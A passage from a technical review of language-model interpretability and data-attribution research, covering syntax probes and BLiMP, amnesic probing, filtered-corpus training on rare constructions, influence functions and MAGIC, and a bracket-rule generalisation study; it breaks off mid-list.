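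Nobody could use these probes to pick the model with the best grammar. But Agarwal and colleagues go further and conclude that probing doesn't predict performance "at all", and 32 models are too few to show that. The p-value for the structural probe implies a 95% confidence interval for the slope of roughly −0.04 to 0.30, and a slope of 0.30 would be quite useful. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the models are closely related, including five versions of Llama and four of GPT-2.

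They also fitted separate lines for each of 13 grammatical phenomena. The probes showed no relationship with subject-verb agreement or with filler-gap dependencies, where a phrase such as "what" belongs with a gap later in the sentence, although both phenomena should depend heavily on sentence structure. The only significant results were for anaphor agreement (the "themselves" and "herself" pairs), where the structural probe had an adjusted R² of 0.268 and the orthogonal probe 0.364.

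Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this exception is a coincidence, partly because of a control probe. A model with generally better vectors might do better on both syntax probes and BLiMP, even if it didn't use the syntax. They therefore trained a probe on the distances between words of the same part of speech in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignores context. These distances are unrelated to syntax, but the probe unexpectedly predicted scores on irregular word forms, so a probe can evidently predict a grammar score without finding any syntax. But adding the control probe to the regression for anaphor agreement barely changed the structural probe's slope (from 0.165 to 0.168), and the result remained significant, so the control probe doesn't explain this exception, though it may still be a coincidence.

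An average over all links could hide a relationship with the one link that matters, such as the link between "dogs" and "bark". For four difficult BLiMP sets, Agarwal and colleagues therefore checked whether the probe found this critical link and whether the model passed the same pair. In three of the sets, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. If the probe finds the link in a share p of the sentences and the model passes a share q of the pairs, unrelated outcomes would match in a share

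pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When q is 0.5, the match rate expected with no relationship is 0.5 for any p. The result therefore looks like no relationship in models that were close to guessing. The result is less informative where p and q are far apart, because the match rate can't exceed 1 − |p − q|. If a probe found 90% of the links and a model passed half the pairs, they would match at most 60% of the time, however closely the two were connected.

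Finally, they compared probe scores for sentences in pairs that a model passed with scores for sentences in pairs that it failed. Only 8 of the 67 sets had significantly higher scores for the passed pairs in at least five models.

The whole study ran on single graphics cards, though training probes for the largest models took up to four days. Pretraining Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models studied, on about 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ floating-point operations by the 6ND rule. That would take about 23 years at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

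### The probe, the test or the link between them

The probability of a sentence is an imperfect measure of its grammar because it also depends on the sentence's length, how common its words are and how plausible its meaning is. People often write sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", so a model trained to predict text should give such errors a fairly high probability. BLiMP reduces the problem by using closely matched pairs of sentences, but Graichen and colleagues note that this limits it to phenomena that fit into such pairs, and that the benchmark gives very different cases equal weight.

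Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 ordinary sentences, made ungrammatical versions by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a linear probe to distinguish the two from the last token's vector. In models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the probe did better than sentence probability on BLiMP and two other English grammar tests. It did worse than probability on pairs that differed only in plausibility, so it wasn't merely detecting strange sentences. On BLiMP, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23 to 0.31 with the sentence probabilities.

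Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the vectors of grammatical sentences, averaged those of ungrammatical ones, and classified new sentences by their position along the direction from one average to the other. This direction worked across many grammatical phenomena and, to some degree, across languages. As a check, they applied the method to the token just before the error. Accuracy there stayed within 3 points of a probe with shuffled labels.

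So the failure in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* doesn't extend to linear probes in general. A full dependency tree may be the wrong thing to look for. To choose between "bark" and "barks", a model must represent whether the subject is plural, but it can do this without encoding the distance between every pair of words in a form that a 256-dimensional probe can recover.

The weakest part of comparing models by probe score seems to be the assumption that those with more decodable syntax trees make more use of them. All 32 models could rely on syntax and still differ on BLiMP because some know irregular verbs better, and a model could have perfectly decodable trees that later layers ignore. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that multiplying the activations of a few attention heads in Pythia 1B by a constant changed BLiMP accuracy. Performance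 improved on filler-gap dependencies and on agreement across intervening phrases, two of the areas where probe scores had not predicted performance. Internal components evidently do matter for grammar, at least in that model.

A model may also contain information that a probe misses. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, gave four models arithmetic questions and tried to read one digit of the question from the vector of the prompt's last token. An ordinary probe was right at most 52% of the time, even after training on 45,000 questions. But when Merin compared versions of a question that differed only in that digit, a probe on the differences averaged 79% to 88% accuracy in three of the models. The digit had affected the vector, but too little for the ordinary probe to detect among everything else that varied between questions.

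Merin also found the reverse in Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts about the capital of the country containing a given city. From layer 12 on, a probe at the last token identified the unnamed country with 92% to 100% accuracy. Replacing the entire vector there with one from another prompt did not change the answer, but replacing only the part that represented the country at an earlier token usually did. The model used the country's identity at the earlier token rather than at the last one, where researchers normally probe.

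### Removing what the probe finds

The standard reply to the problem of unused information is to remove it and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. If a probe uses a direction w of length 1, they can remove it from a vector h by subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

After researchers remove one probe's directions, a new probe may still find the same information along another direction. In iterative nullspace projection, they therefore train a linear probe, remove its directions, train another on what is left, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then pass the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer.

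Removing many directions would damage any model, so they also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Before any removal, it was as high as 94% because BERT's input included the words it had to predict in this version of the experiment.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
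|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find the starts and ends of phrases quite well, but removing this information didn't hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.085 with the effect of removal on word prediction, though six properties are too few to estimate the true correlation reliably.

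"Amnesic Probing" concludes that dependency information is important for predicting words. The experiment is poor evidence for that, because removing this information meant removing 738 directions from BERT's vectors, which have only 768 dimensions. Hardly anything remained, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful. In another control, the researchers gave BERT the correct labels and retrained the prediction layer. Word-prediction accuracy recovered to 92.7% for detailed parts of speech but only 73.8% for dependency labels, so the procedure had also removed other useful information.

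*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment. This time, with the iterative method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones, for both dependency labels and detailed parts of speech. The paper then tried LEACE, which removes all the linear information about a property while changing the vectors much less. For dependency labels, LEACE needed to remove only 41 directions. This lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 86.8%, while removing random directions lowered it to 93.7%. BERT's prediction layer therefore does seem to use dependency information, but removing that information lowers accuracy by about 7 points rather than 87.

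Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers and found that only 19% used interventions. Probing has become less common, and they think this may be because researchers are aware of its limits.

### Deleting one direction is not enough

Many researchers use a simpler version of this test, deleting only the direction the probe found. If performance hardly changes, they conclude the model didn't need the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe after such deletions and found that the information was still there. In one model, the new probe was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 98.7% for the old probe before the deletion.

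Jiang gives the example of a vector that contains the same value y twice, as (y, y), with a probe that reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second. Either way, y is still in the vector, so the deletion can't show whether the model needs y.

The experiments used artificial tasks, not English grammar. In one, Parity, the model receives a string of zeros and ones and must report at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Jiang fine-tuned two small pretrained models on it, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M (a recurrent design that doesn't use attention), and removed up to 256 of the 768 directions by iterative projection. The relative loss was

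(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

Removing several syntax directions together eliminated 71% of Pythia's above-chance accuracy and 89% of Mamba's, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated 2.4% and 1.3%. If Pythia had started at 100% accuracy, with chance at 50%, it would have fallen to 64.5%. Deleting single directions had suggested that these models barely depended on the syntactic information.

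The size of the effect is uncertain. The loss for Pythia had a standard deviation of 0.35 over four fine-tuning seeds. In the pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs reached the point where a new probe did no better than chance, so Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds. But the losses could be too high as measures of how much the models need this particular information, because the removed directions may contain other useful information. Random directions don't control for that. Restoring the correct labels, as Elazar and colleagues did, would help.

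The method also removes only information that a linear probe can detect. In one run of a small Mamba model, 23 deletions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, about chance, but the model still solved Parity. The model may have encoded the answer nonlinearly. Jiang notes that earlier attempts to remove nonlinear information blocked one kind of nonlinear probe but not another, so nobody can yet be sure of removing a property completely.

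The layer where a probe works best may not be the layer that matters most, either. On a bracket-counting task, Pythia's probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. This makes it risky to choose each model's layer by probe accuracy, as Agarwal and colleagues did, though it doesn't locate the computation, because single deletions measure only how fragile a layer is.

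### Probes and output probabilities

A model can give the wrong answer even when a probe finds the right one. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that much of this seemingly hidden knowledge may already be in the output probabilities. They gave Qwen3-0.6B sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, but the model answered "yes" every time.

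They compared three measures by their AUC, which here measures how reliably each ranks valid conclusions above invalid ones. The first, the text of the answers, had an AUC of 0.5 because every answer was the same. The second was the margin, the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" just before it answers. The third was a linear probe, always tested on logical structures it hadn't seen in training.

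| Model | Margin | Probe | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

The smallest model answered "yes" for all 1,200 conclusions, but it favoured "yes" over "no" by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. Adjusting the threshold with a single number fitted on other logical structures raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it lowered the margins until about half were negative.

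The remaining gap is sometimes larger. Villuri and colleagues also asked the 0.6B model where an ant would end up after two or three moves on a grid. On that task, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The 4B model got 82 of the logic questions wrong, and the probe classified 63% of those correctly. But part of the probe's success on the logic task came from the conclusions alone. A probe trained without the premises still reached 0.817, probably because some false conclusions were implausible.

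A probe should therefore beat the best prediction from the output probabilities, not just from the answer text, before anyone describes what it finds as hidden. Wang and colleagues' grammar probe did better than BLiMP scores, which already come from probabilities. But which probabilities to use depends on the question. The probability of a whole sentence reflects everything that makes the sentence likely, whereas the margin between "yes" and "no" concerns only the question asked. Comparing probes with output probabilities would also be useful for visual evidence that a model encodes but doesn't use, since some of that evidence may already affect the probabilities of the possible answers.

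## Which training text gives a language model an ability?

English speakers accept "a beautiful five days in Texas", although "a" doesn't normally go with a plural noun and "a five days" is wrong. Small language models also tend to give the correct version a higher probability. A model could have learned this from the few such phrases in its training text, or from more common phrases with a similar structure, such as "a few days". Grammar tests and syntax probes may show that a model handles the phrase well, but the result would look the same whichever phrases it learned from.

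Researchers can test directly whether certain text gives a model an ability by removing that text and training again. They choose a grammatical construction, write a filter to find the sentences containing it, and delete those sentences from the corpus. They then train a new model from random parameters on the remaining text and test it on the construction. Removing any text may harm a model, so they also need a control model trained on the original corpus minus an equal amount of unrelated text. Only a drop in performance larger than the control's is evidence that the deleted sentences helped the model learn the construction.

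Measuring the finished model alone can't replace retraining it on different text, because its parameters don't show what that training would have produced. Even if researchers found an attention head that responded only to phrases like "a beautiful five days", the head could have developed from examples of such phrases or from related ones like "a few days".

Searching the training corpus can show that a model could have learned a fact there, but not that it did. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *LUMOS* that researchers can't use outputs and probes to tell memorising from generalising unless they also know what was in the training data. They tested OLMo 2, a family of models with a public corpus. The 32-billion-parameter model got at least 80% of questions right when the corpus contained the facts, and about 44% when the questions concerned later events. Part of this gap arises because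 they discarded questions about later events if any of three models had answered an open-ended version correctly.

### A rare phrase without its examples

*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) applied the design to phrases made of an article, an adjective, a numeral and a plural noun. Their corpus, BabyLM, has 100 million tokens, a realistic amount for a human learner. Their filter found 2,448 of these phrases in 11.5 million utterances, or about 0.02%. The models were transformers with 97 million parameters, and each result is an average over three seeds.

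The test had 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the corpus. Each came with four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A model passed only if it gave the correct phrase a higher score than all four. The score was

(1/n) · log( p(phrase | context) / p₀(phrase) )

where n is the length of the phrase, p is the model's probability and p₀ is the probability based only on how common each word is in that model's training text. Dividing by p₀ matters because deleting sentences also changes word frequencies, which would otherwise affect the comparison between variants.

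In two more variants, Misra and Mahowald replaced the 2,448 phrases with scrambled ones instead of deleting them. The table includes the variant with the order "five beautiful a days".

| Training text | Order tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | a beautiful five days | about 70% |
| Phrases deleted | a beautiful five days | 47% |
| Phrases scrambled | a beautiful five days | about 43% |
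| Phrases scrambled | five beautiful a days | 37% |

Deleting every detected example lowered the models' scores by 23 points, so the examples helped, but much of the ability came from elsewhere. The last two rows show that after more than two thousand examples of the scrambled order and none of the real one, the models still did better on the real one.

A model that scored phrases at random would pass all four comparisons 20% of the time, because they all involve the same correct phrase, and that phrase would have a one-in-five chance of ranking first. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which would be right if the comparisons were independent. The 47% result is well above both figures. Simple models that predict each word from only the previous one or three words scored 0%, so short word sequences don't explain the result.

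To find out which other text was responsible, they deleted further material as well as the phrases themselves:

- 15,781 phrases with other determiners, such as "the usual forty dollars fine";
- 55,373 phrases like "a few plums", where "a" goes with a plural;
- 62,744 cases that treat a plural measure as a single unit, which include the "a few" phrases and sentences such as "Five miles is a long way to go";
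- 571,874 cases of "a" or "an" before an adjective, so that adjectives and numerals followed the article equally often.

After each deletion, the researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. For the control, they deleted as much text as in the largest of these deletions, choosing it at random from material that fit none of the four descriptions.

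Deleting the phrases with other determiners made almost no difference, although they look the most similar to the test phrases. The other three deletions lowered the score of the correct test phrases by more than the control did. Deleting the measures treated as single units made the test phrases 36.5% less likely on average. The effects were smaller when the original 2,448 phrases stayed in the corpus, so the related constructions matter most to a model that has seen no examples of the phrase itself.

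This is good evidence that "a few days" helps a model learn "a beautiful five days". The adjective result is weaker evidence of grammar, because the same deletion also affected a model that uses only the previous three words. The experiment also measured only the correct phrase's score, not whether it was still higher than the faulty versions' scores. A deletion could have made all five versions less likely without making the model worse at telling them apart.

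The variety of the examples mattered too. Misra and Mahowald split the 2,448 phrases into a half with repetitive wording ("a great many things" occurs 42 times) and a half with more varied wording. Models trained with the varied half generally gave new phrases higher scores than models trained with the repetitive half.

### Direct and indirect evidence

*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) uses a distinction from research on how children learn language. Direct evidence for a construction means sentences that contain it, and indirect evidence means other sentences from which a learner could infer that it is grammatical. Misra and Mahowald found that indirect evidence helped models learn one rare phrase, but that phrase might be a special case.

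Patil and colleagues' *Filtered Corpus Training* (2024) covered 15 grammatical phenomena, using Wikipedia text and sentence pairs from the BLiMP grammar test. Dai, Zhou and colleagues reused its filters in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) and report that removing all of a phenomenon's direct evidence generally had modest effects. The share of sentences removed ranged from under 0.01% to about 18%. For a few phenomena, such as the passive, the filter removed the construction only where it occurred with the words used in the test. Success on these phenomena means that a model can apply a familiar construction to new words, which is less surprising than learning a construction without any examples.

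Some abilities are preferences between two correct forms. English speakers can say "gave the dog a bone" or "gave a bone to the dog", which linguists call datives, and they tend to put the shorter phrase first. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, trained models on 88 million words to find out where this preference comes from. They filtered the baseline model's training text so that it contained 66,822 datives.

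Yao and colleagues measured how strongly a model preferred to put the recipient first ("give the dog the bone") in each of 2,000 test sentences. They then correlated this preference with how much longer the recipient (the dog) was than the thing given (the bone). A negative correlation means that the model prefers to put the shorter phrase first.

| Datives in the training text | Correlation |
|---|---|
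| In their original form | −0.43 |
| Each dative in both forms | −0.33 |
| Each dative in the opposite form | 0.03 |
| None | −0.24 |
| None, and no similar verb phrases | −0.22 |

The preference was weaker but still present when the training text contained no detected datives. Reversing all the datives cancelled the preference but didn't produce the opposite one, presumably because the rest of the text still favoured putting short phrases first.

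Yao and colleagues tested that explanation by removing the datives and similar verb phrases and reordering every remaining sentence. When shorter phrases came first throughout the corpus, the models preferred short-first datives. When longer phrases came first, the preference disappeared, and when the main word of each phrase also came last, it reversed. A general tendency in the text can therefore give a model a preference about a construction absent from its training text. However, the reordered sentences are hardly English, so the experiment shows that this mechanism is possible but is weaker evidence of how much it contributes in ordinary training.

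These studies disagree on how much indirect evidence helps. Yao and colleagues cite *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* as finding that indirect evidence is less important than direct evidence.

### Filters, seeds and model size

A model trained "without" a construction has usually been trained on some examples of it, because no filter finds everything. Misra and Mahowald's first filter caught only 29 of 49 phrases that they had identified by hand. After two revisions it caught 17 of 18, and the one it missed contained a typo. But 18 is a small sample, and a filter that misses one phrase in five would still catch at least 17 of 18 about 10% of the time. Such a filter would leave roughly 600 phrases in the corpus.

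They therefore checked whether a few hundred stray examples could teach a model a construction. They replaced 300 of the phrases with a scrambled order, left the others alone, and found that accuracy on the scrambled order hardly changed. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the rest of English doesn't help a model learn a scrambled order, so 300 real examples might help it more than 300 scrambled ones.

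Yao and colleagues checked 4,000 supposedly dative-free utterances by hand and found one dative, which suggests that the whole corpus contains about 2,250 undetected datives. They added the same number of datives in the opposite form to cancel out the undetected ones. The estimate of 2,250 is closer to a best guess, though they call it a conservative upper bound. If the corpus contained 9,000 undetected datives, a sample of 4,000 utterances would still include at most one about 9% of the time.

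Another weakness is the small number of seeds. Dai and colleagues trained five models that differed only in their starting parameters. The standard deviation of the models' accuracies was 0.4 points on one phenomenon but 7.9 on another, which concerns words like "themselves". With three independent seeds per variant, a difference of 6 or 7 points on the second phenomenon could easily be chance. The 23-point drop for "a beautiful five days" is much larger, but many of the finer differences between variants are not.

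Researchers use small models because each question needs its own training runs. Misra and Mahowald trained 114 models, each taking 21 hours on one graphics card. They used six runs for each version of the corpus because they tuned the learning rate separately for each, to avoid favouring the full corpus, and then added two more seeds. By the 6ND rule (six operations per parameter per training token), 114 runs of a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens would take over two years at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

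It is unclear how well the answers carry over to larger models. Dai and colleagues cite one study in which training data had correlated effects on small and large models, and another in which the most influential texts for larger models shared fewer words with the test input than those for smaller models. If both are right, the same sources may matter for models of every size, while larger models generalise further from them.

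### Estimating a removal from gradients

Filtered training also requires researchers to guess in advance which text matters. Ideally they would score every sentence in the corpus, but retraining once per sentence is out of the question. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect of each removal from one trained model and its training data. As Dai and colleagues write it, the estimate for sentence i is

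f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) · qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

- θ is the list of the trained model's parameters, and θ₋ᵢ is what it would be after training without sentence i.
- f is the behaviour of interest, expressed as a number that changes smoothly with the parameters, such as the loss on a test sentence.
- N is the number of training sentences.
- gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on sentence i. It gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on that loss.
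- H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. They describe how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and so how far the parameters can move before the rest of the data holds them back.
- q is the gradient of f, which converts a shift in the parameters into a change in behaviour.

At the end of ideal training, the gradients of all the sentences sum to zero. Removing sentence i leaves an imbalance of gᵢ/N, and the parameters shift by about H⁻¹gᵢ/N until the remaining gradients sum to zero. Multiplying this shift by q gives the change in f. If f is a loss and the change is positive, the model would do worse without the sentence.

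Suppose the model is a single number θ, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, 4. Here H = 1, and if f is θ, then q = 1. For the data point 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing this point would change θ by −6/4 = −1.5. The mean of the other three numbers is 2, so the true change is −2. With thousands of data points, this error would be negligible.

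Neural networks pose more serious problems. The argument assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, but a network's loss has many valleys and training usually stops before the bottom of one. Dai and colleagues explain that the formula then indicates how the trained model would respond to a change in a sentence's weight, but does not directly predict the result of retraining. The Hessian is also too big to compute, since it would have about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries for their model of 67 million parameters. They use EK-FAC, a common approximation that replaces it with much smaller matrices for each layer.

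### Scoring the estimates against real training

The only way to know whether such estimates are any good is to retrain some models after all. The usual test is the linear datamodeling score. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, describe the steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each missing the same share of the examples, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on a test example.
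3. Predict each of these losses with the estimation method, without retraining.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and the real losses.

A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing. Because only the ranks count, a method can score well even if its predicted effects are all a hundred times too large.

The name comes from datamodels, which learn the effects of removal from retrained models and don't use gradients at all. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images. They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a different random half of the images. For every test image they then fitted

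predicted margin = θ₀ + Σⱼ θⱼ, summed over the training images j in the subset

The margin is the classifier's score for the right category minus its highest score for a wrong one, and θⱼ is the estimated contribution of training image j. On new random halves of the training set, these sums had a correlation above 0.99 with the real margins, which were averaged over 100 retrained models per subset to remove the effects of the random seed. Simple addition works surprisingly well, given how complicated training is.

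Ilyas and colleagues also removed sets of 10 to 1,280 training images selected for their likely effect on a test image, and the correlation between predicted and real changes was still 0.96. They estimated that, for about half of a sample of 300 test images, removing 250 or fewer well-chosen training images would make the classifier wrong. Retraining without those images confirmed the estimates for over 90% of the sample.

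Training the 300,000 classifiers was feasible because each took only 17 seconds and the project could reuse them for every test image. The project trained about four million models in total, including those for other subset sizes and a set of satellite images. Nobody could train that many language models of any useful size.

*MAGIC* replaces the retraining with an exact calculation. Give each training example a weight wᵢ, where 1 means present and 0 means removed, and fix the seed and the order of the data so that the final model depends only on the weights. The effect of new weights is then approximately

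f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂wᵢ) · (wᵢ − 1)

The derivative ∂f/∂wᵢ is the influence of example i on the final output. MAGIC computes it by going backward through the training run, from the last step to the first, and adding up the effect of the example's weight on the outcome at each step. This avoids approximating the derivative with a Hessian.

With 1% of the data removed at random, MAGIC scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10, while the best earlier methods scored about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, and the earlier methods, including EK-FAC, did no better than guessing. MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, because its formula is a linear approximation around the full dataset and the true effect is nonlinear.

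For each quantity it explains, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation as training the model once. It also needs a training procedure in which small changes to the weights of training examples have smooth effects, which sometimes means modifying the procedure or ignoring the first few hundred steps. The language-model results are for fine-tuning only, so they don't show that the method can trace an ability to pretraining text.

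A high score on random removals isn't enough for questions about constructions, either. Removing a random 1% of BabyLM would remove about 24 of the 2,448 phrases like "a beautiful five days", whereas the filter removes them all. If a model learns as much from a hundred examples as from two thousand, removing any one of them has almost no effect, and adding up the individual effects will badly underestimate the effect of removing them all. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) names redundancy and distracting text as two things that make estimates for language models less accurate.

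### Searching a whole corpus for indirect evidence

Dai and colleagues used influence functions to find indirect evidence without guessing what it looks like, and then retrained to check. For each of Patil and colleagues' 15 phenomena, they ranked 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by their influence on a model's preference for the grammatical sentence in BLiMP pairs. Accuracy on the pairs changes in jumps, which gives no useful gradient, so they used the smooth loss

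−log σ( log p(grammatical) − log p(ungrammatical) )

where σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. They filtered out the direct evidence, deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained (about 2.5% of the corpus), and trained again with the same starting parameters and data order. The control lost 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency, and they tested all the models on pairs that had played no part in the ranking.

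Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than the control did for every phenomenon and all five starting points. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. Deleting sentences chosen because they shared words with the test pairs had less effect. Deleting the indirect evidence for a different phenomenon usually had almost no effect, with a median drop of 0.3 points, so the method had not just found sentences that help with grammar in general.

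Differences between the two tests may reconcile this success with the finding that EK-FAC did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. *MAGIC* tested whether estimates could rank random removals by their effect on a single test example. Dai and colleagues combined hundreds of test pairs and deleted only the top-ranked sentences. A noisy ranking can still put many important sentences near the top. Dai and colleagues note that their experiment doesn't show that the scores predict how large an effect will be.

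Some of the sentences look like plausible indirect evidence. For pairs such as "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves" versus the same sentence with "herself", one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". In both the pair and this sentence, the pronoun has to agree with a plural subject even though another noun is nearby. Other sentences are close to direct evidence. For agreement between "those" and a noun, "those products" counted as indirect only because the filter's word list did not include "products".

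The biggest drops were mostly on phenomena the models had not learned well. On one, they scored 31%, worse than guessing. In such cases, the deleted sentences may have supported a habit that happened to suit the test's templates rather than a grammatical rule. An exception was a phenomenon involving "only", where accuracy was 82% and the extra drop was 42 points.

Dai and colleagues also found that deleting 60,000 sentences of direct evidence did less damage than deleting the indirect evidence, for the five phenomena with enough direct evidence to test. But they chose the direct evidence at random and the indirect evidence from the top of the ranking, so this doesn't mean that direct evidence is less valuable per sentence. Direct evidence was in fact overrepresented among the most influential sentences. Deleting the most influential sentences of each kind would be a fairer comparison.

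Computing the influence scores took 190 hours on L40S graphics cards. Training the five original models and the 270 retrained ones used to test the scores took about 5,700 hours on the faster H100. MAGIC would not have saved much computing time here, because it needs three to five training runs for each quantity it explains. The 15 phenomena and five models give 75 quantities, which would require 225 to 375 runs.

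A list of influential texts is hard to interpret without retraining. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier studies of pretraining data did not check whether high-scoring examples had the property in question. A text might score highly because of another feature that often occurs with that property. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of large language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. For now, the estimates are most useful for choosing which of millions of possible removals to test by retraining.

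## Which rule will a model follow on unfamiliar inputs?

Models trained on the same data can learn different rules, because several rules may fit the data equally well. For example, a model can turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front. The two rules give different questions only for sentences like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary isn't the main one. If the training data has no such sentences, a perfect score on familiar inputs doesn't show which rule a model learned.

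In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) investigated whether measurements on familiar inputs can predict which rule a model will follow on unfamiliar ones. They trained hundreds of small transformers, measured attention in each, and compared the measurements with the models' behavior on out-of-distribution inputs. This is close to the kind of study Belinkov wanted, in which researchers train many variants on the same data and then measure them.

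### Brackets that fit two rules

The models classify strings of brackets as true or false. The depth at position j is

d(j) = (number of "(" up to j) − (number of ")" up to j)

The counting rule accepts a string if the depth ends at 0. The nesting rule also requires that the depth never falls below 0, so each closing bracket must match an earlier opening bracket.

| String | Depth at each bracket | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in |
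|---|---|---|---|---|
| (())() | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0 | True | True | Training |
|)))( | 1, 0, −1, −2, −3, −2 | False | False | Training |
|)((( | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2 | False | False | Training |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | Out-of-distribution test |

The training data had 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets. Half satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so either rule would give perfect accuracy on this data. The out-of-distribution test had 1,000 strings that satisfied only the counting rule. A model's score is the share of these strings it rejects, which is 0% for a model that counts and 100% for one that checks nesting.

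Li and colleagues varied the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads per layer (two or four) and the strength of weight decay (three values), which pulls parameters towards zero during training. They trained each of the 18 combinations with five sets of starting parameters and three data orders, which gave 270 models. All reached at least 99% accuracy on in-distribution strings, but their out-of-distribution scores ranged from 0% to 100%. In some cases, changing only a seed moved the score by over 90 points.

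The models formed three clusters. In the first, 66 models accepted every test string, as the counting rule requires, and 61 of these had only one layer. The second cluster leaned towards the nesting rule, which requires rejecting every string. Only three models did so and only 28 rejected at least 90%, so models in this cluster usually followed the rule only approximately. Li and colleagues see the clusters as evidence that models either follow a rule or don't, with little in between, which describes the counting models much better than the nesting ones.

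The 18 models in the third cluster followed an unexpected rule: they accepted a test string if it began with "(" and rejected it if it began with ")". They scored about 55%, because about 55% of the test strings begin with ")". They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, where it would get half of the false ones wrong. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. Many other one-layer models scored near 55% partway through training, so Li and colleagues suspect that models learn the shortcut early and later suppress it on familiar strings only. Weight decay would then remove what is left of it. Whatever the explanation, a model can follow a rule on unfamiliar inputs that has no visible effect on familiar ones.

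No one-layer model learned the nesting rule, probably because the rule requires working out the depth at each position and then checking whether any depth is negative. Attention in the first layer can do the first step by averaging +1 for each "(" and −1 for each ")" up to that position, which gives a number with the same sign as the depth. A second layer can then check for negative values. Weight decay favoured the nesting rule in two-layer models and the counting rule in the others.

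### Heads that track depth

A model answers at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues measured how much attention this marker gives to each bracket. They call a position with negative depth a violation. A head tracks depth on a string if it gives every violation more attention than any other bracket, or every violation less. It counts as a hierarchical head if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

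There are two main types of hierarchical head:

- A violation-detecting head gives more attention to the violations.
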